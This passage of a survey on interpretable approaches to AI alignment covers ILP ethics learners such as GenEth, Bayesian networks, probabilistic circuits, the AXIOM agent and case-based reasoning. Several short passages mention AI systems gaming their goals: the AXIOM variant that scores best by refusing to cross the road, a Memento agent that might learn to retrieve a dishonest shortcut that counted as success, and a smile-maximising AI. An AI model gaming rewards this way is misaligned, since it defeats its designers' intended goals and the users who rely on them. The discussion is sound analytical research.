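A few researchers have used ILP to learn norms, a task closer to alignment than learning family trees. The best-known system is Anderson and Anderson's GenEth (2014). They argue that autonomous machines should follow explicit principles supported by a consensus of ethicists, and should make no decisions where ethicists disagree.

An ethicist gives GenEth a dilemma with two possible actions, names the features that matter, scores each action on each feature and states which action is better. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. It then uses ILP to find a principle, expressed as minimum differences between scores, that agrees with all the ethicist's verdicts and with none of their opposites.

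In the main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. The features are whether an action prevents a collision, keeps the car in its lane, respects the driver's autonomy, keeps to the speed limit and prevents imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. On the first three features, taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the second set of scores is subtracted from the first, which gives (0, 2, −2).

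After four cases, GenEth's principle prefers an action to the alternative if any of these conditions holds:

- It is better at staying in lane by at least 1.
- It is better at preventing a collision by at least 1.
- It is at most 1 worse on staying in lane, at most 1 worse on autonomy and at most 3 worse on preventing harm.

Anyone can read this principle, and a careful reader will find a terrible flaw in it. Suppose a person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. By the ethicist's scores, leaving the driver in control is 2 points better on autonomy, 2 points worse on preventing harm and equal on everything else. This satisfies the last condition, so a car following the principle would leave the driver in control and hit the person.

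Anderson and Anderson include this situation as their sixth case, with the opposite verdict, so GenEth has to revise the principle when it reaches that case. The lane condition has a similar flaw, because it favours staying in lane however much harm that does. None of the six cases sets staying in lane against harm to a person, so they don't force GenEth to drop the condition. An ethicist who reads the principle can spot the gap and add a seventh case before a car meets the situation. This is an advantage over a network trained on the same verdicts, which would also have gaps but no list of conditions to read.

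Anderson and Anderson tested their principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compared the system's judgements with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent. That is a fairly good result for a system that learned from so few cases, but people had made the task much easier by choosing the features and scoring the actions. GenEth did no perception, so on a real road something else would have to recognise a person ahead and rate the danger as a 2 rather than a 1. Any mistake in that step would carry over into the judgement based on the principle.

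Other systems of this kind are about as narrow. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes two relatives of GenEth, one that advises on biomedical dilemmas and one that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Like GenEth, both learn which of two actions is preferable. GenEth's principle for a care setting compares actions on a short list of features, such as honouring commitments and minimising harm, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) uses ILP to fill in missing ethical rules for customer service.

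More recently, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) applied ILP to criminal law. In *XAI-LAW*, they translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into logic by hand and used an ILP system to learn further rules from past verdicts. Some of the legal terms were vague. For instance, the line between robbery and theft by snatching depends on how tightly the stolen object clung to the victim's body, which has no objective measure. Their program works out a separate outcome for each degree of tightness, which shows exactly where the law is vague but leaves a person to decide which degree applies. They recommend the program as an aid to judges rather than a replacement.

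### The growth of the search space

All these learners handle small problems, and some arithmetic shows why. Each condition in a rule is a predicate with variables filled in. With k binary predicates (relations between two things) and v variables, there are k × v² possible conditions. The number of rule bodies with four different conditions is then:

10 predicates, 4 variables: 160 conditions and 26,294,360 bodies

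20 predicates, 6 variables: 720 conditions and 11,104,365,420 bodies

Doubling the predicates and adding two variables multiplies the number of bodies by more than 400. Since a hypothesis is a set of rules, n possible rules make 2ⁿ possible hypotheses. Popper never examines most of them, because each failed test rules out many others, but it must still search an enormous space.

Many of these rules are copies of one another with the variables renamed. For example, "there is a small blue piece" can be written with B for the piece and C for its size, or the other way round. Recognising every copy is at least as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are connected in the same way. In their work on symmetry breaking, Cropper and colleagues therefore used a faster test that misses some copies but always keeps at least one version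 of each rule.

The test made a large difference on some tasks. In one, Popper had to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. With up to seven variables per rule, generating hypotheses took 125 seconds without the test and 4 seconds with it. With nine variables, Popper hit the one-hour limit without the test and needed 17 seconds with it. Across 449 tasks, total learning time fell significantly on 128 and rose on 12.

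However, removing copies cannot stop the growth. If a six-variable rule uses one variable in its conclusion, there are only 120 ways to rename the other five, so even a perfect method would leave more than 92 million of the 11 billion bodies. Allowing a fifth condition multiplies the original number by 143, which more than cancels this reduction.

*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) describes a program, Shrinker, which removes rules that are pointless whatever the examples are. Shrinker can infer from the background knowledge that no number is both odd and even, so a rule that requires both can never apply. It can also infer that every odd number is an integer, so a rule that requires both has a redundant condition. In the paper's small illustration, eight relations on lists and numbers give at least 3,183,545 possible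 rules, and the number of possible hypotheses has almost a million digits.

Ten seconds of this preprocessing reduced learning time on 178 of 419 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and increased it on 18. On one game task, learning time fell from ten hours to 33 seconds. The gains are large, but the tasks are still small. Popper could use at most six variables and ten conditions per rule, and it took 353 seconds to learn how the score changes in rock, paper, scissors without Shrinker and 51 seconds with it. This work lets ILP learn somewhat longer rules, but ILP is still far from learning programs with thousands of interacting parts.

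### Choosing the language and preparing the data

Somebody also has to restrict which rules a learner may consider. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing these restrictions, known as the language bias, a major challenge. If they are too loose, the search may never finish, and if they are too tight, the learner cannot express the right answer. This problem affected Shrinker, which lowered accuracy on 24 tasks and raised it on 15. The main reason for the drops was that Popper does not let a variable appear twice in one condition. Popper had worked around this limit with longer rules, some of which Shrinker removed as redundant.

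The language bias is also useful for safety. If a bank leaves race out of the permitted predicates, no learned rule can mention race. A rule about addresses could still have much the same effect, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example.

Noise causes a different difficulty because, under the strict definition of the task, the rules must get every example right, even mislabelled ones. Some newer systems instead attach a penalty to getting each example wrong, and look for the hypothesis with the lowest total of these penalties and others, such as one for the length of the rules. This works, but designers have to set the penalties, and the system can't distinguish a rare and dangerous exception from a labelling error unless someone has given the exception a high penalty.

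Raw data may be the hardest problem. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, wanted rules to explain the weather symbols forecasters put on a map of north-eastern Italy. Their data were hourly grids of cloud, humidity, temperature and wind at six heights, which their ILP system could not use directly. They turned the grids into images, reduced most of these to a few levels of intensity, and used separate software to find and track blobs. For humidity and temperature, they discarded small blobs because experts told them large fronts matter more. Only then could they write logical facts, such as which hours a cloud spent over a given town.

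The ILP system learns readable rules from these facts, but the rules do not show the choices that produced those facts. For example, if a small patch of humid air caused a storm, a rule about fronts would not show that.

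## Probabilistic graphical models

A rule learned by an ILP system either applies or does not, so it cannot easily express that wet grass often, but not always, means rain. Probabilistic graphical models handle this by attaching probabilities to the links between variables. Strict rules are still possible as a special case. Peharz (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that probabilities of only 0 and 1 behave like ordinary propositional logic.

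### A network with three variables

The arrows in a Bayesian network never form a loop, and a node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete situation, a program multiplies one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

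where the vertical bar means "given". The usual teaching example is a lawn. Rain wets the grass, a sprinkler wets it too, and people rarely run the sprinkler when it rains. The arrows therefore go from rain to sprinkler and from both of these to wet grass:

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, and the sprinkler runs on 1 percent of rainy days and 40 percent of dry ones. The probability of wet grass is 0 with neither cause, 0.8 with rain alone, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone and 0.99 with both. Someone looks out of the window and sees wet grass. There are four cases to consider:

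- Rain and sprinkler: 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00198
- Rain only: 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.1584
- Sprinkler only: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288
- Neither: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0 = 0

These add up to 0.44838, and the two cases with rain make up 0.16038 of that. So P(rain | wet) = 0.16038 / 0.44838, or about 0.358. Seeing the wet grass raises the probability of rain, but the sprinkler is still the more likely explanation.

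The graph also saves space. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 80 rows in total.

### What an inspector can do with it

An inspector can ask a Bayesian network for the probability of any variable given any others, so it can answer questions that its designers never thought of. A neural classifier learns only to predict a label from a set of features, and Peharz points out that it can't predict some of the features from the rest. The Bayesian network's probabilities, or "beliefs", also have a clear meaning, whereas MYCIN's numbers mixed probability with the harm of overlooking a disease.

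The inspector can then trace a belief back to the evidence. In the lawn network, the probability of wet grass is 0.802 if it rained and 0.36 if it did not. Seeing wet grass therefore multiplies the odds of rain by about 2.2, from 0.25 to 0.56, or a probability of 0.358. If that figure looked wrong, the inspector could find the table entry responsible.

New evidence can also lower a belief that earlier evidence raised. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler on 30 percent of days, whatever the weather. Seeing wet grass then raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.44, but learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it to 0.22, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Researchers call this "explaining away". Peharz gives the example of a PhD student with bad results who finds a bug in the code and can worry less that the whole theory is wrong.

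Some facts can be read from the graph without any arithmetic. If we add a node for a slippery path, with wet grass as its only parent, every route from rain to the path goes through the grass. So once we know that the grass is wet, learning whether it rained tells us nothing more about the path. Similarly, the auditor in the mortgage example could look for routes from race to the bank's decision and find one that runs through addresses. If the graph is right, this check covers every applicant at once, which testing cannot do.

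With a network whose arrows represent causes, a program can also distinguish between observing a variable and setting it. If a neighbour sees the sprinkler running, the probability of rain falls from 0.2 to 0.006, since people rarely water a lawn in the rain. If the neighbour switches the sprinkler on, the probability of rain stays at 0.2. To calculate the effect of an action, the program deletes the arrows into the variable that the action sets and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

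This distinction mattered in the pneumonia project. A graphical model with a node for treatment could have represented the question of how asthmatics would do without intensive care. It could not have answered the question well, because few asthmatics had gone without that care and the relevant row of the probability table would have been nearly empty. But researchers could have seen from that row that they had too little data, which they could not see from the rule that asthma lowers risk.

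All this depends on the arrows pointing the right way, which observation alone often can't establish. If someone reverses the arrow between rain and sprinkler and recalculates the tables to match, the new tables give a 32.2 percent chance that the sprinkler runs on a given day and a 0.6 percent chance of rain when it does. Both networks assign the same probability to every combination of rain, sprinkler and wet grass, so observing the lawn can't distinguish them. But the reversed network implies that switching on the sprinkler nearly eliminates rain. That mistake is obvious with a lawn, but in a learned network about proteins or share prices, a reader may not be able to tell that an arrow is backwards.

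### The cost of an answer

A node with 20 yes-or-no parents needs a probability table with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows. That is too many for a person to read, and few datasets contain enough data to estimate them all. Designers can replace the table with a short formula, for example by assuming that each cause acts independently, but the network's accuracy then depends on that assumption.

Getting an answer out of the network can be even harder. The amount of computation needed for an exact answer depends on the graph's treewidth, which measures how tangled the graph is. The procedure for finding the treewidth ignores the directions of the arrows and draws a line between any two parents of the same node. It then removes the nodes one by one, each time connecting all the remaining neighbours of the removed node to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any node has when it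 is removed, using the order of removal that makes this number as small as possible.

A chain of variables has a treewidth of 1, however long it is, and the lawn network has a treewidth of 2. For yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of k, the standard exact methods need a table of about 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries, which is 2,048 for a treewidth of 10, about 2 billion for 30 and more than 2 quadrillion for 50. A 50-by-50 grid of variables has a treewidth of at least 50. So MIRI's suggestion that people could at least query a network of 100,000 nodes is right if the network is nearly a chain, but exact queries may be infeasible for a grid of 2,500 nodes.

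Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) describes both results. In 1996 Chickering proved that finding the best graph for a dataset is also NP-hard. Even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops.

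These worst-case results make it very unlikely that one method will be fast on all networks, but a particular network may be easy. Learning programs can find the best graph for up to about 100 variables, and good ones for thousands. They can also search only graphs of low treewidth. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that this restriction does little harm on real datasets and might even improve predictions on new data.

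Two further results are less encouraging. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that, under standard assumptions about complexity, every family of graphs whose treewidth keeps growing has some choice of parameters for which inference time grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth. So no arrangement of the links avoids the problem entirely. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) credits Dagum and Luby (1997) with a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. But a strict logical rule is a probability of 0 or 1, so its guarantee does not cover the networks most like readable rules.

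A network for one branch of medicine can probably stay within these limits. It is harder to see how a network for a general-purpose AI could, because nearly everything in the world has some connection to many other things.

### When the answers are approximate

Large models therefore usually rely on approximation. A common method, variational inference, replaces the true distribution with the closest one of some simpler kind, often one that treats the variables as independent. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses this method and notes that assuming independence makes the calculation feasible but neglects real dependencies.

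When the grass in the lawn example is wet, rain and the sprinkler depend heavily on each other, because at least one of them must have occurred. The standard version of the method gives no probability to combinations that the model rules out, such as wet grass with neither cause. An approximation that treats rain and the sprinkler as independent can exclude that combination only by giving one of them a probability of 1. The best such approximation gives the sprinkler a probability of 1 and rain a probability of 0.007. The correct probability of rain is 0.358, about fifty times higher, so the approximation is badly wrong even though every table in the network is correct.

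This matters for alignment because a system that uses the approximation will act on 0.007, so someone who works out the exact answer from the tables will predict its behaviour wrongly. Inspectors would have to query the system with the same approximation it uses to make decisions, and also check how far those answers are from the exact ones.

Sampling, the other common approach, can miss rare events. A program simulates many cases and counts how often something happens. A run of 10,000 cases will usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million event, so the program will estimate its probability as zero. Special methods can steer the simulation towards rare events, but somebody has to know which events to look for, and a safety inspector may be most worried about disasters that nobody has listed.

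### Variables that nobody named

The lawn network is easy to read because a person chose its variables. Often the data leave out something important, and a learning algorithm adds a latent variable, one that nobody observed. Suppose the records cover the sprinkler and the grass but not the weather. The algorithm could add a hidden variable with two states, A and B, and adjust the network's tables until they fit the records. State A might be rain, or it might be some mixture of rain, dew and a neighbour with a hose. Swapping A with B would not change the fit, and many other sets of tables would fit equally well, so fitting the records does not favour the version that matches a human concept.

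A person can make a good guess at what one hidden variable represents by checking when it is in state A, but interpreting half a million hidden states looks much more like interpreting a neural network. Wentworth's essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that even hand-written labels hide this problem. A commenter replied that the title goes too far, since a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000. But the commenter also expected a probabilistic model scaled up to general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data. People can't understand a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion.

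­The largest recent probabilistic models are already moving that way, with hidden states by the hundred thousand.

### Probabilistic circuits

Peharz describes graphical models as easy to write down but "hard to run". Probabilistic circuits are an attempt to fix this. A circuit is a calculation made of three kinds of node. Leaves give the probabilities of single variables, product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same group. To compute a probability that leaves out a variable, a program sets that variable's leaves to 1 and runs the calculation as usual. This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, according to Leland and Choi's *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025). Circuits can still be hard to run, because some distributions need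 enormous ones.

A circuit gives exact answers, which is useful for inspecting it. For example, a suitable circuit trained on text can give the exact probability that a certain word will appear in the next hundred words. With an ordinary language model, people have to estimate this by generating many continuations. But each sum node in a circuit amounts to a latent variable that selects among the node's inputs, and training does not label these variables, so people can get exact answers about the words without understanding how the circuit arrives at them.

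In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest probabilistic circuits so far, a hidden Markov model that moves from one hidden state to another and produces a character or word fragment at each step. They raised the number of hidden states from 32,768 (2¹⁵) to 524,288 (2¹⁹). A full table of moves between that many states would have 275 billion entries, so they used a compressed form with fewer than a billion.

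On text8, a test of predicting text character by character, the larger model needed 1.57 bits per character, where lower is better. The smaller one needed 1.69, and the best diffusion model (a kind of neural network) in the comparison needed at most 1.47. The gap was much wider on a collection of a billion words, where the circuit had a perplexity of 190, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely word fragments. The best diffusion model had a perplexity of about 40 or less. The circuits also did worse than neural networks on small images. Making circuits bigger may not be enough to catch up, since *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) notes that larger circuits often bring diminishing returns.

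Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, looked for the causes by comparing circuits with Transformers, the neural networks behind present language models. One cause is that circuits predict by averaging a limited set of distributions, and the average is rarely sharp enough for language, where the next word is sometimes almost certain. Replacing this step with the kind of output layer that Transformers use let a hidden Markov model match a small Transformer on one set of news text, but not on a larger set of encyclopedia articles. However, the new output layer is not part of a circuit, so the model can no longer give exact answers to other questions.

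The other cause is that the circuits Zhao and colleagues studied fix in advance which parts of a text they combine, and in what order, while a Transformer determines this separately for each text. They tested this with artificial data in which each item depended either on a nearby item or on a distant one. A circuit with the right layout had a loss of about 3.15, close to the Transformer's 3.02, but with the wrong layout its loss was about 6.3. Real language has both kinds of dependency. Joining circuits with different layouts helped on artificial data but made no difference on the news text. Zhao and colleagues proved that circuits with looser restrictions can represent more while still giving exact answers, so the problem may lie partly in training, though nobody yet has a training method that closes the gap.

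Probabilistic programming is one of the more readable approaches. A person writes the model as a program, and general-purpose software does the inference. ProbLog, a language from KU Leuven in Belgium, adds probabilities to the facts of Prolog, so its programs look much like the rules an ILP system learns. Its developers released a new version in September 2026. But a short program can define a very densely connected network, and keeping the program short doesn't reduce the computation needed for inference.

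### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) is the best recent example of a probabilistic system that chooses its own actions and whose workings people can still read. It learns simple video games from pixels without a neural network or gradient descent. The first of its four parts groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts the next pattern and reward from the player's action and the nearest other object. Each part adds components when its existing ones do not fit what happens on the screen, and AXIOM regularly merges redundant components in the fourth part.

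AXIOM's developers tested it on ten games they had designed, with 10,000 steps of play in each, against two strong deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. AXIOM won some games easily. In Gold, for example, where the player collects coins and avoids dogs, it scored 190 while the others scored −26 and −21. The paper reports that AXIOM matched or beat both agents in every game, but in its results table AXIOM trails both in Cross and Drive. AXIOM was also smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

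People can see much of what AXIOM has learned. In a game like Breakout, a plot of its expected rewards has a cluster of punishments along the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. People can also use this structure to repair AXIOM. When the developers changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved. The developers could avoid this by making it identify objects by shape instead.

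One result illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals. In the game Cross, the player gains a point for crossing a busy road and loses one for each collision. AXIOM's developers tested a version without its built-in drive to seek information, and after a few collisions it stopped trying to cross. Its score of −7 was the best of any version or rival system. The model was readable and the reward was simple, but the highest-scoring agent did not play the game as intended.

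AXIOM is readable largely because its designers built in the assumptions that the world consists of objects with positions, colours and shapes, and that the nearest object is the one that matters. The games suit these assumptions, since every object is a single-colour patch. The paper leaves Atari games and Minecraft to future work and says that AXIOM would first need a way to discover such assumptions for itself. If it did, people would again have to work out what the discovered concepts meant. AXIOM also relies on the independence approximation that failed badly in the lawn example, so its stated beliefs need checking too.

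That future work may have to happen outside VERSES AI, the company behind AXIOM. In June 2026 the company announced that it would stop all AI research and development, for reasons that included its limited capital and the state of its product (VERSES AI, 2026). Its chief scientist, Karl Friston, resigned. Companies run out of money for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the method, but AXIOM has lost its main sponsor before anyone has shown that it works beyond simple games.

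## Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning stores old problems and their solutions in a case base, whereas logical rules and probability tables summarise past experience. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) credit such systems with an "inherent transparency", because a user can look at the cases behind an answer. Someone who could not follow a table with a million rows can still read about last year's patient and object that today's patient is different.

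### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza describe a cycle in which the system *retrieves* the stored case most like the new problem, *reuses* its solution, *revises* that solution if it fails a test, and *retains* the result as a new case.

Suppose a program in a pub judges whether customers are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Anna has had 5 drinks in 2 hours without a meal. The case base contains two earlier customers:

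- Ben had 5 drinks in 2 hours with a meal, and was under the limit.
- Carla had 8 drinks in 4 hours without a meal, and was over the limit.

The program gives each feature a similarity score s between 0 and 1. For drinks and hours, the score is 1 minus the difference divided by the range of possible values (10 drinks and 5 hours here). For the meal, it is 1 if the customers match and 0 if they don't. The overall similarity is an average in which each feature has a weight w:

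similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Ben's similarity to Anna is 1 for drinks, 1 for hours and 0 for meal, while Carla's is 0.7, 0.6 and 1. With equal weights, Ben's overall similarity is 0.67 and Carla's is 0.77, so the program copies Carla's result and classifies Anna as over the limit. If a designer triples the weight on drinks, Ben's similarity rises to 0.80 and Carla's falls to 0.74, so the program copies Ben's result instead and classifies Anna as fit to drive.

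If a breathalyser then shows that Anna is over the limit, the program corrects its answer and stores Anna as a third case. The next customer with the same figures will get the right answer. The new case also changes the answer for some customers who resemble Anna more than Ben, but for no one else.

The program often has to adapt an old solution, not just copy it. To value a three-bedroom house, it might take the sale price of a similar two-bedroom house and add £40,000 for the extra bedroom. A buyer who is shown only the earlier sale can't tell where the £40,000 came from.

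### What a precedent reveals

Anna can read Ben's record and point out that he had eaten. If the pub finds that Ben's breathalyser was faulty, it can delete his case and end its influence at once. Precedents could also have helped doctors catch the mistake in the pneumonia project. A case-based program would probably have matched new asthmatic patients with earlier ones who survived, and so repeated the rule learner's mistake. But if the records included treatment, a doctor checking the precedent would have seen that the earlier patient went straight to intensive care, a fact the asthma rule left out.

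Ben's record doesn't show why drinks count three times as much as meals, or why the program doesn't use body weight. It also helps little in predicting what the program will do with the next customer, because that depends on all the cases and weights together. Some older systems kept more of the reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza describe CASEY, a heart failure program that stored a causal explanation with each diagnosis. But it got these explanations from a detailed causal model of the heart, which somebody had to build first.

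### Whether precedents help people check answers

People tend to find precedents convincing. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) gave people predictions of drinkers' alcohol levels, explained by a case, by a rule or not at all. Cases were clearly more convincing than rules. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham also found that precedents with a short justification made a program more useful to clinicians treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection.

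But a convincing explanation isn't much help if the answer is wrong. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson's *Cases are King* used a similar task with 89 participants. Each participant saw predictions about 12 pub customers, and roughly half the predictions were wrong. Participants rated whether the explanation was good and convincing, and whether they would trust the program in future. Some explanations gave only the most similar case. Others added the most similar case with the opposite result, so in the example Anna would see both Ben and Carla.

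Gates and colleagues expected this counterexample to improve the ratings, but it lowered all three. They treat this as evidence against counterexamples. But a counterexample can reveal that a decision was close, and lower trust may be sensible when half the predictions are wrong. The study measured people's opinions, not whether they caught the mistakes, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

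*Position* (Dodge, 2022) collects less favourable evidence. In two studies, people judged explanations that cited similar cases less fair than other kinds. Dodge co-wrote one of these studies, which concerned predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. For 16 percent of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Dodge also quotes *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg et al., 2021), which found that rule-based and example-based explanations both seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and that neither improved their performance.

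Dodge mainly objects to explaining a model's answer with similar cases when the model reached that answer in some other way. He accepts that the explanation is sound if the program does decide by finding the nearest cases, as the pub program does. So his objection doesn't apply to true case-based reasoning, but the finding about bad advice still does. An auditor would need to look for contrary cases as well as read the precedent the program offers.

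### Giving a goal through judged cases

Aamodt and Plaza mention Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "chair" cannot be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. A system can instead represent such a concept by its instances. "Acceptable behaviour" may well be such a concept. Designers could then judge a set of cases and let the system extend their judgements to new ones. They would not need to write a rule or have the system learn one, the way GenEth does.

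Common-law courts work partly in this way, and law supplied some of the best-known case-based programs. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, dealt with trade secret disputes. It compared cases along dimensions that people had chosen, such as how far the owner had disclosed the secret to outsiders. It cited precedents for one side, pointed out how they differed from the present dispute, and cited competing precedents for the other side. An inspector could see exactly where the two arguments diverged, but HYPO didn't produce a verdict, so a person still had to choose between them.

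Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, from the early 2000s, applied similar ideas to engineering ethics. It drew on published decisions by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. A person described a new dilemma in a restricted language, and SIROCCO suggested relevant past cases and provisions of the society's ethics code. McLaren compared these suggestions with what the board had cited, and SIROCCO matched the board's citations better than a standard text-search program did. This is evidence that SIROCCO could find relevant material, but not that it could make ethical decisions, which McLaren did not design it to do.

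However, the same precedents can support different decisions, depending on how the system measures similarity. Suppose designers have approved of an AI assistant keeping a user's medical secret in one case and warning the police about a planned assault in another. A user then confides a plan to steal from an employer. This new case is closer to the first if the similarity measure gives confidentiality a high weight, and closer to the second if it gives harm to others a high weight. The designers avoided writing down how to trade off these values, but the weights still determine the trade-off.

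Researchers who model legal reasoning have met the same problem. *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon) describes a tool for explaining a set of decisions with a theory made of facts, rules, values and preferences. Caputo (2026) also points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that several rules may fit the precedents equally well, and that judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy. He adds that values play a larger part when a new case differs in important ways from the old ones.

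### Case repositories for language models

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed aligning language models with judged cases as well as general principles. They tried parts of their process on legal advice, starting with 33 questions that people might ask an AI. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

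In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts made a difference. For the game company, these facts included whether any users were children and whether its advertisers also collected data. The language model GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question by varying these facts. In one variant the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company.

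In the last step, members of the public judge five types of response to each case, from a refusal to a specific answer with legal facts. They rate how appropriate each one is and how likely it is to harm them or others, and they can correct badly written cases. These judgements serve as precedents for new questions.

This process makes one hidden part of case-based reasoning more visible, because the experts say which features matter and why. It also lets a community replace precedents without retraining a model. But the 2023 paper was a proposal with preliminary examples, and didn't test whether a model with such a repository behaves better. The same research group has since worked on using precedents to guide decisions by people and AI. Caputo, who now collaborates with them, argues for combining cases with principles. That seems sensible, since people can use a principle to explain why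 a precedent applies, and a case to show what the principle means in practice. But it loses some of the original appeal, because people must again agree on principles.

### Forgetting, distance and novelty

A growing case base takes longer to search. Eventually, finding a useful case can take more time than the case saves, which researchers call the utility problem. Deleting cases keeps the search fast, but *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) showed that it can also leave the system unable to solve problems it could solve before.

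Their system estimated the value of houses. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store at most 75, after which it had to delete an old case to add a new one. Under one common policy, it scored each case by multiplying how often the case was useful by the effort it saved, then subtracting the effort of checking it, and deleted the case with the lowest score. By the end, the system could solve only 80 percent of the problems under this policy, compared with 86 percent when it deleted cases at random.

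Smyth and Keane's own policy kept the figure at 100 percent by protecting cases that no other case could replace, most of which were outliers. This raises a safety concern, because a precedent about a rare disaster may be irreplaceable, yet a system that favors frequently used cases will tend to delete it. Smyth and Keane's policy is also limited because it estimates which cases are irreplaceable by assuming that future problems will resemble the stored ones. Computers can search much faster now than in 1995, but greater speed doesn't remove this limit.

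Adding features can also leave the nearest stored case hardly nearer to a new problem than any other. If 1,000 cases are described by 10 yes-or-no features, with every answer as random as a coin toss, the nearest case will almost certainly match the new problem on at least 9. With 1,000 such features, the nearest case will match on only about 55 percent and the farthest on about 45 percent. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem milder, but irrelevant ones still add noise.

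Leaving features out is no safer. Dodge shows that removing one feature can reorder a case's nearest neighbours. For example, two drivers may look alike to an insurer that records their mileage and speeding but not their drinking.

A situation unlike anything in the case base still has a nearest case, however poor the match. Designers can have the system stop and ask a person when the best similarity is too low, which is an advantage over a rule that applies without any measure of how unfamiliar the situation is. But the system can only detect novelty in the features it records. Yudkowsky describes an AI that made people happy only to get smiles. If the case base records only whether people smiled, a plan to produce smiles directly will look like an excellent match. If it also records how the smiles came about, the plan will look unfamiliar and the system can ask. But the designers would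 have to think of recording this before they knew about the danger.

### Case memories for language-model agents

Case-based reasoning has recently returned as a form of memory for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent that stores each task, the plan it used and whether the plan succeeded. When a new task arrives, a neural network turns its description into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the past tasks with the most similar lists. A language model then reads these cases and writes a new plan. In symbols, the probability of an action a in situation s with case base M is:

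π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the stored cases c, μ is the probability of retrieving a case, and p is the probability that the language model chooses the action after reading it.

The cases are readable, and the ones the model receives can be logged. The other two parts are much harder to inspect, because a neural network helps determine μ and the language model determines p. In another version of Memento, a small network learns to predict which cases will lead to success, so the agent may retrieve a case because it tends to lead to reward rather than because it resembles the task. If a case contains a dishonest shortcut that counted as a success, the network could learn to select it, though a person could still find the case in the memory and delete it.

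However, deleting cases has much less effect in Memento than in an older system. Smyth and Keane noted that a pure case-based system can't solve any problems without cases. On a collection of research questions, Memento scored 59.9 out of 100 with no cases, 64.5 with four, its best result in that comparison, and 63.9 with 32. Most of its ability therefore came from the language model and its tools, and would remain if someone deleted every case.

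The memory helped more on unfamiliar sets of questions, adding 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. But over five rounds of learning, accuracy rose even without a case memory, from 78.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 80.5 to 85.4 percent with the learned memory. The improvement over time is therefore weak evidence that the agent was learning from its cases.

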